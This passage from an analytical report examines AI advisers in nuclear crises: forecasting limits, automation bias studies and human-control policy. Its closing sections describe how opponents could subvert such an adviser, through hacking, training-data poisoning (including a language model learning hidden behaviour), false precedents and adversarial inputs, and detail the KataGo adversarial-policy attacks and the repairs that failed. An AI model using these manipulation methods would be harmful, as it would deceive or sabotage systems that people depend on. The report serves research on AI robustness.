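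CSIS argues that warning software would be unlikely to predict war on weak evidence, because wars are rare in the data it learns from. This is partly right, but the same tendency could make the software slow to detect a real attack.

Attacks are so rare that even a warning system that seems very accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 periods of unusual military activity leads to an attack, and a system catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless periods. In a million periods, it would correctly warn of 99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its warnings would be real. If AI cut the false alarms by a factor of ten, about half of the warnings would be real.

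More reliable warning would be a major improvement, and Geist and Lohn think it could reduce the danger of accidental escalation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also sees room for AI to improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Engineers could measure how often such a system raises false alarms, since harmless activity happens all the time, but they could test how many nuclear attacks it would catch only in simulations.

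### What 50 peaceful crises would prove

Suppose there had been 50 similar, independent nuclear crises and none had led to nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war in each crisis was p, the chance of avoiding it in all 50 was (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 6%, and smaller when p is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the risk per crisis is about 6%.

The record would provide very little information about risks below that level. The chance of getting through 50 crises without nuclear war is 95% if the risk is 0.1% per crisis and 61% if it is 1%. The record is only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower risk, so someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would end up just 61% confident in the lower one. But over the next 50 crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 5% under the lower risk and 40% under the higher one.

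The real record is shorter. A well-known dataset by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig contains 20 nuclear crises, according to Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, analyses these as 52 pairs of opposing states ("dyads"), but pairs from the same crisis are not independent evidence. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count only cases in which one state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use nuclear weapons if it did not get it, rather than every crisis between nuclear-armed states. They find nine since 1945.

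| Cases without nuclear war | 95% upper bound on the risk per case | How much likelier the record is at 0.1% risk than at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the example) | 6% | 1.6 times |
| 20 (Kroenig's crises) | 14% | 1.2 times |
| 9 (Downes and Glaser's cases) | 28% | 1.1 times |

The actual risk could be far below these upper bounds. The bounds assume that the crises are similar, which *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* gives good reason to doubt. It argues that the safest kind of crisis is likely to be relatively common in such datasets, because leaders enter those crises more readily. If only five of the 50 crises in the example were of the most dangerous kind, the upper bound for that kind would be 45%. The bounds also assume that crises are independent, but leaders learn from earlier ones.

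Near misses can add some evidence, but analysts disagree about how close each one came to war. Bennett, who wrote a chapter on case studies and nuclear risk, thinks such studies are unlikely to yield a clear figure for that risk. He expects them to be more useful for deciding which paths to nuclear use deserve attention.

### What 10,000 simulated crises would add

A program could play 10,000 simulated crises. If 100 ended in nuclear war, it could report a risk of 1%, plus or minus about 0.2 percentage points. That margin accounts for sampling error, the chance variation in how many games end in war, but not for any differences between the simulated crises and real ones.

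Suppose nuclear war in the simulation requires three things to go wrong. The opponent misreads a signal 20% of the time and escalates in 25% of those cases, and the leaders then fail to reach each other in 20% of the escalations. The simulated risk is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%. The true risk is 8% if each real probability is twice as high, and about 0.1% if each is half as high. Running a million games would reduce the sampling error to 0.02 percentage points, but the program would still report 1% whether the true risk was 0.1%, 1% or 8%.

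A language model has no such list of probabilities for a designer to correct, but its habits affect the result in the same way. In Payne's tournament, a deadline was associated with a large change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. Running one version of that game 10,000 times would measure precisely how the model responds to that version, but not how much its response differs from a real government's.

Designers could run the simulation with many different assumptions and report the whole range of results. In this example, the adviser would report that the risk is between 0.1% and 8%, and that all three probabilities matter equally. This would be more honest, and it might encourage leaders to improve their communications, but they still would not know whether the crisis was safe.

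### People lack the same data

Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either. A diplomat who calls the risk "low" has no record of predicting it correctly, so it would be inconsistent to reject an AI's estimate as untested but rely on the diplomat's.

The AI might help people reason better. Davis lists several mistakes leaders make under stress, such as ignoring unlikely events, exaggerating the merits of a favourite option and assuming that an opponent is purely malevolent. A program could keep raising the possibility of an unlikely disaster after tired officials had stopped thinking about it.

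But both advisers lack data, so leaders have reason to distrust both estimates rather than accept the program's. A diplomat's "low" is also easier to recognise as an opinion than a figure of 1.0% from 10,000 games, which looks like a measurement. A busy leader may not ask where the assumptions behind it came from.

Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Nobody can currently show that it can do so for nuclear use. Researchers could test predictions about more common events, such as how China responds to naval patrols, sanctions or military exercises. If a model beat experienced analysts on 500 such predictions, its answers to similar questions would be worth considering. It might still be wrong about a leadership that was losing a war, which is when Keay's simulations suggest nuclear use becomes most likely.

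### Which answers could leaders check?

Much of what an adviser produces would be useful even if its probabilities were wrong, because people could judge it on its merits.

| What the adviser produces | How people could check it |
|---|---|
| An option nobody had considered | Officers, diplomats and lawyers decide whether it is feasible |
| A path to war | Specialists examine whether each step is plausible |
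| A signal that might be misread | Analysts compare it with what the opponent can see, or diplomats explain it to the opponent |
| A forecast of a common, non-nuclear reply | Researchers compare earlier forecasts with what happened |
| A probability of nuclear war | There are too few comparable crises for an adequate check |

An option that officials have overlooked is the easiest kind of advice to check. If an AI adviser suggests offering a joint inspection of a disputed site, officials can decide whether the offer is sensible without knowing how the program produced it. They lose only a few minutes if the suggestion is bad. A claim that no peaceful option exists would be much harder to check, because it depends on the program having considered every option. Leaders should treat that answer as a failed search and keep looking.

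Governments could measure this benefit before a crisis. They could give an AI adviser to half of a group of experienced teams, have all the teams work on the same scenarios, and ask judges who did not know which teams had help to rate their options. If the teams with AI found more good ways out of the crisis, that would be direct evidence that the adviser was useful, and nobody would need to know the probability of nuclear war. The judges should also record the risks each team took, because the adviser might make teams bolder.

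An article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games they play. Researchers could do this for many choices short of nuclear war, but not for a nuclear first strike, because evidence about real leaders is missing and more computing power cannot supply it.

### Could a confident estimate make leaders bolder?

Geist and Lohn warn that if an aggressive state believes it can predict escalation, it might take provocative actions that uncertainty would otherwise have discouraged. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues that changes in leaders' confidence in predictions may matter more than fully autonomous weapons.

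Strategists already know a version of this problem as the stability-instability paradox. If two countries can both retaliate after a nuclear attack, each may decide that the other would never start a nuclear war, and so feel freer to fight a conventional one. An adviser that put the risk of nuclear war at 1% would strengthen that belief. *Threading the Needle* discusses critics of this reasoning, who reply that leaders may be able to win a conventional war but not to keep it from turning nuclear.

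Even an adviser that made each crisis safer could increase the total risk of nuclear war. Suppose a country without an adviser would face ten crises over some period, each with a 2% risk of nuclear war. The chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 18%. If good advice halved the risk in each crisis but encouraged leaders to enter 30 crises instead of ten, the chance would rise to 26%.

Leaders would also tend to choose the options whose risks the adviser had underestimated. Suppose ten possible strikes each carry a 5% risk of nuclear war, but the adviser is equally likely to report half or double the true figure for each. It will almost certainly report a risk of 2.5% for at least one of them. A leader who picks the strike with the lowest figure will then take twice the reported risk.

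Keay's results could be dangerous in this way, although he presents them as exploratory and warns against overconfidence in simple models of war. A leader who heard that simulated nuclear strikes usually stayed limited might become more willing to order one. In Proud Prophet, the 1983 wargame played by American officials, limited strikes led the other side to respond with a much larger attack.

Better information can also restrain leaders. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Pakistan might have been less willing to provoke the Kargil War if it had known that the outcome would depend mainly on conventional forces, in which India had the advantage. An accurate adviser would discourage leaders who underestimate the danger and encourage those who overestimate it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Nobody can check the adviser's estimate either, so leaders would not know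 whether their new confidence was justified.

### Should a state share its adviser with its adversary?

Geist and Lohn describe a "highly optimistic" possibility in which a state gives its adversary a copy of its own AI adviser on escalation. The adversary could then enter a planned move and see what the AI would recommend in response. If it recommended attacking in response to a naval blockade, the adversary might decide against the blockade. Geist and Lohn think that wide access to a sufficiently robust adviser might make miscalculations "nearly impossible".

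The CSIS games offer some indirect support for openness. Players who did not know how Purple used AI responded more aggressively to its final conventional attacks than those who did, although both groups stayed below the nuclear threshold. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The players who lacked information also wanted both sides to understand each other's AI capabilities. But the games involved only 29 people, and CSIS wants larger ones with more players from outside the United States. The games also tested knowledge of a rival's AI capabilities, which is much less than having a copy of its adviser.

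Sharing the program would create serious risks. An adversary could search it for the exact point at which it recommends retaliation, then stop just short. If the adviser recommended a military response to ten aircraft entering the country's airspace, the adversary could send nine. It could also look for inputs that would make the program give bad advice. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should make the adviser secure even if an enemy obtains it, since it would be dangerous to assume that no enemy ever will. That is good engineering practice, but an adviser that is secure against tampering can still reveal how far an adversary can safely go.

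The program would also contain the payoffs its owners had chosen, including how much they feared war. An adversary that learned a government was unwilling to take risks could demand more from it. The owners could remove those values before sharing the program, but the copy would then give different advice from the original. The adversary could not easily confirm that it had received the version in use, or that the leaders would follow the program's advice.

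CSIS proposes a more modest step, which it calls "open skies to open algorithms". Governments and outside experts would discuss where each side uses AI, play crisis games together and agree on limits, perhaps including limits on attacking the systems that help a rival's leaders make decisions. This would reveal much less than sharing a working copy of the adviser, but also provide less reassurance. Some agreement is possible, since Scharre and Depp note that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That statement did not require either country to show the other its software.

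## What happens to human judgement once the machine is trusted as an adviser?

A person with the final say over an AI adviser's recommendations exercises judgement only if they can sometimes tell when the adviser is wrong. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. West Point cadets resisted bad AI advice better than civilians of similar age and education, but the cadets were not senior commanders and the AI had not beaten them at wargames. Rules on human control of nuclear weapons mostly cover who makes the decision, with much less on the advice behind it.

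### When does overriding the adviser help?

Suppose an adviser classifies aircraft as either hostile or friendly and is right 90% of the time. An officer overrides it in 20 cases out of 100, picking those cases no better than chance. The adviser will have been wrong in about two of the 20 and right in about 18. The officer corrects two mistakes and makes 18 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%.

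Overrides help only if the adviser is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

| Overrides per 100 cases | Adviser's errors among them | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 (chance) | 74% |
| 20 | 6 | 82% |
| 20 | 10 (every error) | 90% |
| 10 | 1 (chance) | 82% |
| 10 | 7 | 94% |
| 5 | 4 | 93% |

An officer who overrides this adviser in 20 of 100 cases cannot improve on it. The adviser makes only ten errors, so even an officer who corrected all of them would also reverse ten correct answers and still be right 90% of the time. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, the officer would have to override it in fewer than two cases out of 100 to improve on it.

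Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override the adviser. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, the officer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those. An officer who always backed their own opinion would still be right only 70% of the time, the same as without an adviser.

To do better, the officer needs a reason to think this is one of the other seven cases. The best reason is a fact the adviser doesn't have, such as a private message from the other side's ambassador. Without such a fact, the officer will find it hard to spot the errors of a program that plays better than they do, because its best moves can look like mistakes too.

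This arithmetic treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they often aren't in a nuclear crisis. If striking wrongly is 100 times as bad as waiting wrongly, a leader should reject a recommendation to strike whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 1%. That leader would sensibly reject a lot of correct advice. This is a strong argument for a human veto over attacks, even with an excellent adviser. The argument is weaker when the leader thinks waiting could also be catastrophic, for example because incoming missiles may destroy the country's own forces.

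### How well do people and AI decide together?

The broadest evidence comes from two reviews by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Both measure differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

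| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 review, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. The second case matters more for a superhuman adviser.

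One experiment in that review shows both patterns. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. If people overrode the AI in 20% of cases, for example, it must have been wrong in only 40% of those. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

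This is reasonable, but it weakens the hope that a commander will catch the mistakes of a program that outplays them. A commander's position differs somewhat from that of someone judging hotel reviews, because the adviser may be superhuman at a naval battle and much worse than a diplomat at judging a foreign leader. The relevant comparison is then between the diplomat and the AI on that question, and the diplomat may well know when to overrule the AI.

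Both averages combine experiments with widely varying results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer review found a loss again with more recent AI, but only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did its searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

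*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did not beat the AI alone, even on cases unlike its training data. A nuclear crisis would also be unlike anything in an AI's training data, and people might be expected to help most in such situations.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. In a crisis team, the AI might list possible replies to a blockade while diplomats judge which ones the other government could accept. Having the AI explain its advice is less certain to help. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone.

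### Do people follow bad military advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours it. Both have contributed to military accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after Patriot missile crews relied on incorrect automated identification. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer.

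Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person did the following:

1. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, with five practice rounds.
2. They identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
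4. They kept their first answer or changed it.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge helps them see its limits. But half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. These rates show how easily each group was influenced, which is only part of automation bias.

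In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

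This is good evidence that some future officers can resist bad advice on a task they have learned to do, but weaker evidence that West Point's training is the reason. The cadets had volunteered for a little course credit, took the test three years after the civilians, and were already better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the civilians' 52%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which should happen about half the time when advice is random. For the cadets, that would be about 260 rounds, but the total is 516, close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. So the 45% probably includes many cases in which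 people had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It is generally sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the "thoroughly tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A winning record in wargames would affect officers' trust in the same way, and those who sensibly look for evidence of testing could be the most easily misled if the tests measured the wrong skill.

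A reliable adviser may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Their own experiment could not test this because its advisers were right only half the time.

Research on more senior officers has mostly measured attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, studies of this kind suggest that military people trust AI in principle but are conservative about how armed forces should use and supervise it. Such studies do not establish whether officers would act on that view under the pressure of a crisis, with an impressive program recommending a strike.

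### Time pressure and the next generation

Time pressure should make automation bias worse, because checking takes time. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds both gave people less time and obscured the aircraft more, so the survey cannot show how much of the increase was due to time alone.

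Armed forces want AI partly because it saves time. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven, an American system that helps find targets. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to exercise more judgement, for example by questioning the target list, or they could use it to strike more targets.

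The Israeli system Lavender, which helped select suspected militants in Gaza, shows how hard it is to find out how much people still use their own judgement once they trust a machine's advice. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, repeats a claim by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target, but notes that the claim is largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important human judgement came when commanders chose that level, and an individual operator had little room to correct it.

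Survey evidence only weakly supports Geist and Lohn's impression that younger people are more open to AI advice on nuclear decisions. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, a 30-year age difference changed how often people switched to the AI's answer by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians, but also more worried about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by seven points. So people who are familiar with AI don't necessarily defer to it. But these cadets will only be in their late thirties in 2040, so most senior commanders then will come from an older group that the experiment did not test.

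### Loss of skill

An officer who can spot an adviser's mistakes today may lose that ability by relying on it. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, and the officer overrides ten of every 100 recommendations. If the officer is right about seven of those ten, accuracy rises to 94%. If years of relying on the adviser reduce that to four, accuracy falls to 88%. The officer would then do better to accept every recommendation, but would have no way to notice when the adviser failed in a new situation.

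The clearest evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or changes in workload could explain some of the drop.

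Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who used a standard chatbot to practise mathematics did much better while practising, but scored 17% worse than other students in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

Neither study involved officers, but there is reason to expect the problem to be worse in nuclear crises, because doctors examine patients every day while a leader may face one nuclear crisis in a career, or none. Wargames are one of the few ways to practise, so if an adviser made all the difficult choices in them, its users would not get the practice they need to supervise it. Armed forces could reduce the risk by regularly playing games without the adviser and planting errors in its advice to see who notices.

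AI also reduces the number of people who learn the work. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A smaller team has fewer people who might recognise a bad target, and it trains fewer successors who could do the job without the software.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, as the World Economic Forum (2018) recounts. The early-warning satellites had reported an American missile, and soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

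Petrov had good reasons to override the system. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He was also in an unusual position for someone overriding a machine, because attacks are so rare that any alarm was probably false.

The Petrov case can't prove that a human in the loop prevents disaster, although people often cite it as proof. Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. It is also a single case, and we can't infer from it how often officers would reject a true warning.

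The Petrov case is an even weaker guide to a trusted AI adviser. Petrov distrusted his system, and an officer whose system had been right for 20 years would have had less reason to distrust it. Petrov could also compare the warning with radar, but radar cannot confirm an adviser's prediction that a limited strike will make the opponent back down. If AI made early warning more reliable, people would have fewer false alarms to practise on and more reason to believe the next false alarm.

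### Wargames with an AI adviser

The most direct way to study these questions is to give an AI adviser to some players in a crisis game and not to others. In the experimental wargames described in the European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent*, researchers simplify the rules, keep the scenario the same and change one feature, such as whether players have AI support. A simple game can be played dozens or hundreds of times, so researchers can separate the effect of the adviser from the habits of a few players. Unlike survey respondents, players also make a series of decisions over several turns, with incomplete information, and have to live with their earlier choices.

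*Play to Prevent* makes a good case for the method but reports no results from it. In a later workshop, the European Leadership Network (2026) tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants came from its network of younger professionals and included military advisers. The workshop let them explore how human and machine biases interact, but it was not a controlled comparison of players with and without an adviser. CSIS's 2023 crisis games did not give players their own AI adviser.

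A project reported by the Australian Army Research Centre recorded how people used an AI decision aid when making moral decisions in realistic simulations, though it was about battlefield ethics and not nuclear crises. Researchers usually assume that people will give an aid's information at least some weight. The project's findings suggest that they may not, and its researchers want more work on when people take such tools seriously. This is a reason not to assume that people will trust every AI adviser too much.

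None of these projects tests Geist and Lohn's claim that winning wargames would make commanders trust an adviser. An experiment could give every team the same adviser but let only half of them first watch it beat strong human players. All the teams would then play a crisis game in which the adviser made several good recommendations and one dangerous one. If the teams that had seen it win followed the dangerous recommendation more often, watching it win would have caused unjustified trust.

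Such an experiment would need about 97 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of teams following the bad advice. That is about 194 teams in total, roughly four times the 48 that Lamparth and colleagues recruited for their crisis game.

### Does the danger fall as the adviser improves?

The RAND participants expected the danger to be greatest just after an AI adviser is introduced. Geist and Lohn think such an adviser could eventually make fewer mistakes than unaided people. If the technology arrives in peacetime, they add, developers may have time to make it more reliable, or at least to learn its limits, before anyone depends on it.

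This is plausible for the adviser's own mistakes, but the danger also depends on how many of them people catch. The invented numbers below show how the two could work against each other.

| | Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Share that people miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adviser, closely watched | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Older adviser, slightly better and widely trusted | 40 | 90% | 36 |
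| Older adviser, much better and widely trusted | 20 | 90% | 18 |

In the second row, the adviser makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but more of them get through because people have stopped checking. In the third, it has improved enough to make up for the lost checking on average. The RAND participants could be right in the long run if the adviser improves faster than its users become complacent.

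Nuclear advice makes this harder in two ways. Nuclear crises are so rare that an AI adviser could spend 20 years in service with little or no experience of the situation it was built for. Developers also replace AI models often, and each replacement may fail in ways that users have not learned to recognise. A long record of reliability could therefore belong mostly to earlier versions, while the newest one is still in its riskiest period.

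### Do rules on human control cover advice?

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not limit how much of the reasoning behind that decision a machine may do. It is also not a treaty and has no means of verification.

American law has a similar gap. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That policy covers only the steps after the president decides. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it covers the design of weapon systems, which do not include an adviser that only recommends a strike.

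In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" clearly includes advice, but an officer who passed on an AI's recommendation without understanding it might still count as a human in the loop. A later administration can also replace the policy.

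In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Its subject includes the warnings and assessments that leaders receive through those systems, as well as the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But the resolution does not bind the nuclear powers, and it does not cover planning and intelligence tools outside the nuclear command system.

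The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is the text that deals most directly with advice. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues note, it includes a provision that states should train people who use military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025, UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a draft with a similar provision on detecting and reducing automation bias. Both texts address the risk that a person in charge will still rely too heavily on a machine, but the declaration is not legally binding and the draft covers only autonomous weapons.

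Nuclear commanders describe their plans for AI in much the same terms as the rules. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help the command handle information and inform leaders faster, but that it must never make decisions for them. This position excludes an automatic launch but allows an AI adviser that gives leaders information faster. Commanders give few public details of the tools they already use, so outsiders cannot judge how far software has moved from sorting information to recommending what to do.

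A rule on AI advice would have to cover how people use it. Leaders could record their own view before seeing the adviser's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments, so that others could see when the advice had changed their minds. Governments could also require regular exercises with planted errors and report how many the players caught, at least to legislators with security clearance. A rival would find such rules much harder to verify than a promise to keep humans in control. The rules would also take time to follow, and a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning might not record a view first.

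## Can an opponent deceive or misread an AI adviser?

An opponent could probably deceive even a superhuman AI adviser. The best evidence comes from Go, where researchers trained programs that lost to amateurs but beat a superhuman program in 97% of games. Several attempts to repair the weakness have failed. Deceiving an adviser in a real crisis would be harder, since the opponent may have nothing to practise on and only one try. Even if nobody deceives the adviser, wrong beliefs about it are dangerous, because its own government may trust it too much or a rival may attack after wrongly concluding that it can be fooled.

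### Why an enemy changes the problem

Geist and Lohn point out that when people use software to plan a route or schedule a meeting, everyone involved usually wants it to succeed. A route planner may misjudge the traffic, but other drivers aren't trying to mislead it. In a nuclear crisis, the other side gains from the adviser's mistakes, so it has every reason to look for them. An ordinary error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the adviser will fail. A flaw that appears in one situation out of 10,000 hardly matters to a driver, but an enemy who knows about it can create that situation on purpose.

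Geist and Lohn describe three ways to subvert an adviser. The first is hacking, which threatens any computer system. An intruder might change the program's inputs, its output or the text on the leader's screen, so the leader could receive bad advice even if the program worked perfectly. A government would protect such a system carefully, but its rivals would also try especially hard to break into it.

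The second is tampering with the data the adviser learns from. An insider or hacker could do this, or someone could plant false examples in public data. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) explains that a language model can pick up unwanted behaviour from training examples whose final answers are correct, so checking the answers would not reveal the problem.

An opponent can also influence the data without tampering with it, by setting a false precedent. Suppose a country holds large exercises near a border and sends its troops home each time. A simple statistical rule estimates the chance that the next exercise is a real attack as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of harmless exercises so far. After two exercises the estimate is 25%, and after 18 it is 5%. The country could then disguise an attack as the nineteenth exercise. People can be misled in the same way. Egypt held repeated exercises near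 the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise.

The third is manipulating the information the adviser receives after training. Researchers have made an image-recognition program give an image whatever label they wanted by making changes too small for people to see. In a crisis, an opponent would have to do something similar with troop movements or public statements, which is much harder than changing pixels. Geist and Lohn think this is possible in principle, even for an opponent with no access to the adviser. Defences have improved, but *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that each tends to stop the attack it was designed for but not later ones.

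### What happened in Go

The strongest Go programs are now far better than any person. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. He had studied KataGo for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that he had put his chance of winning at about 10% even with the head start. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game.

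Yet KataGo has lost no-handicap games to opponents much weaker than Shin. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself, and learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo would respond to any position, but could not see the settings inside KataGo's network.

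The first attacker used a trick involving the scoring rules, which worked when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a handwritten rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained a second attacker, which exploited a different weakness. It let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

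More thinking time only partly helped KataGo. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimate could stay high for many moves after its position had become hopeless.

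### The attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against one of the repaired versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that version, the attacker won 47% of games with a slight variation of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three fixes: more of this training, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each.

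| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. The rates cannot be compared exactly across repairs, because the attackers and the amount of search differed. The repairs did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. A 27% win rate is still a serious problem, because the attacker plays badly and KataGo is superhuman.

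*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixed type of network reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, the test used 24 recorded games by the original attacker, and earlier repairs had also worked against that attacker before failing against new attackers. Shin played for territory in the ordinary way in his 2026 match, so the match doesn't show whether the latest KataGo still has the weakness.

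### Would a wargame adviser have the same weakness?

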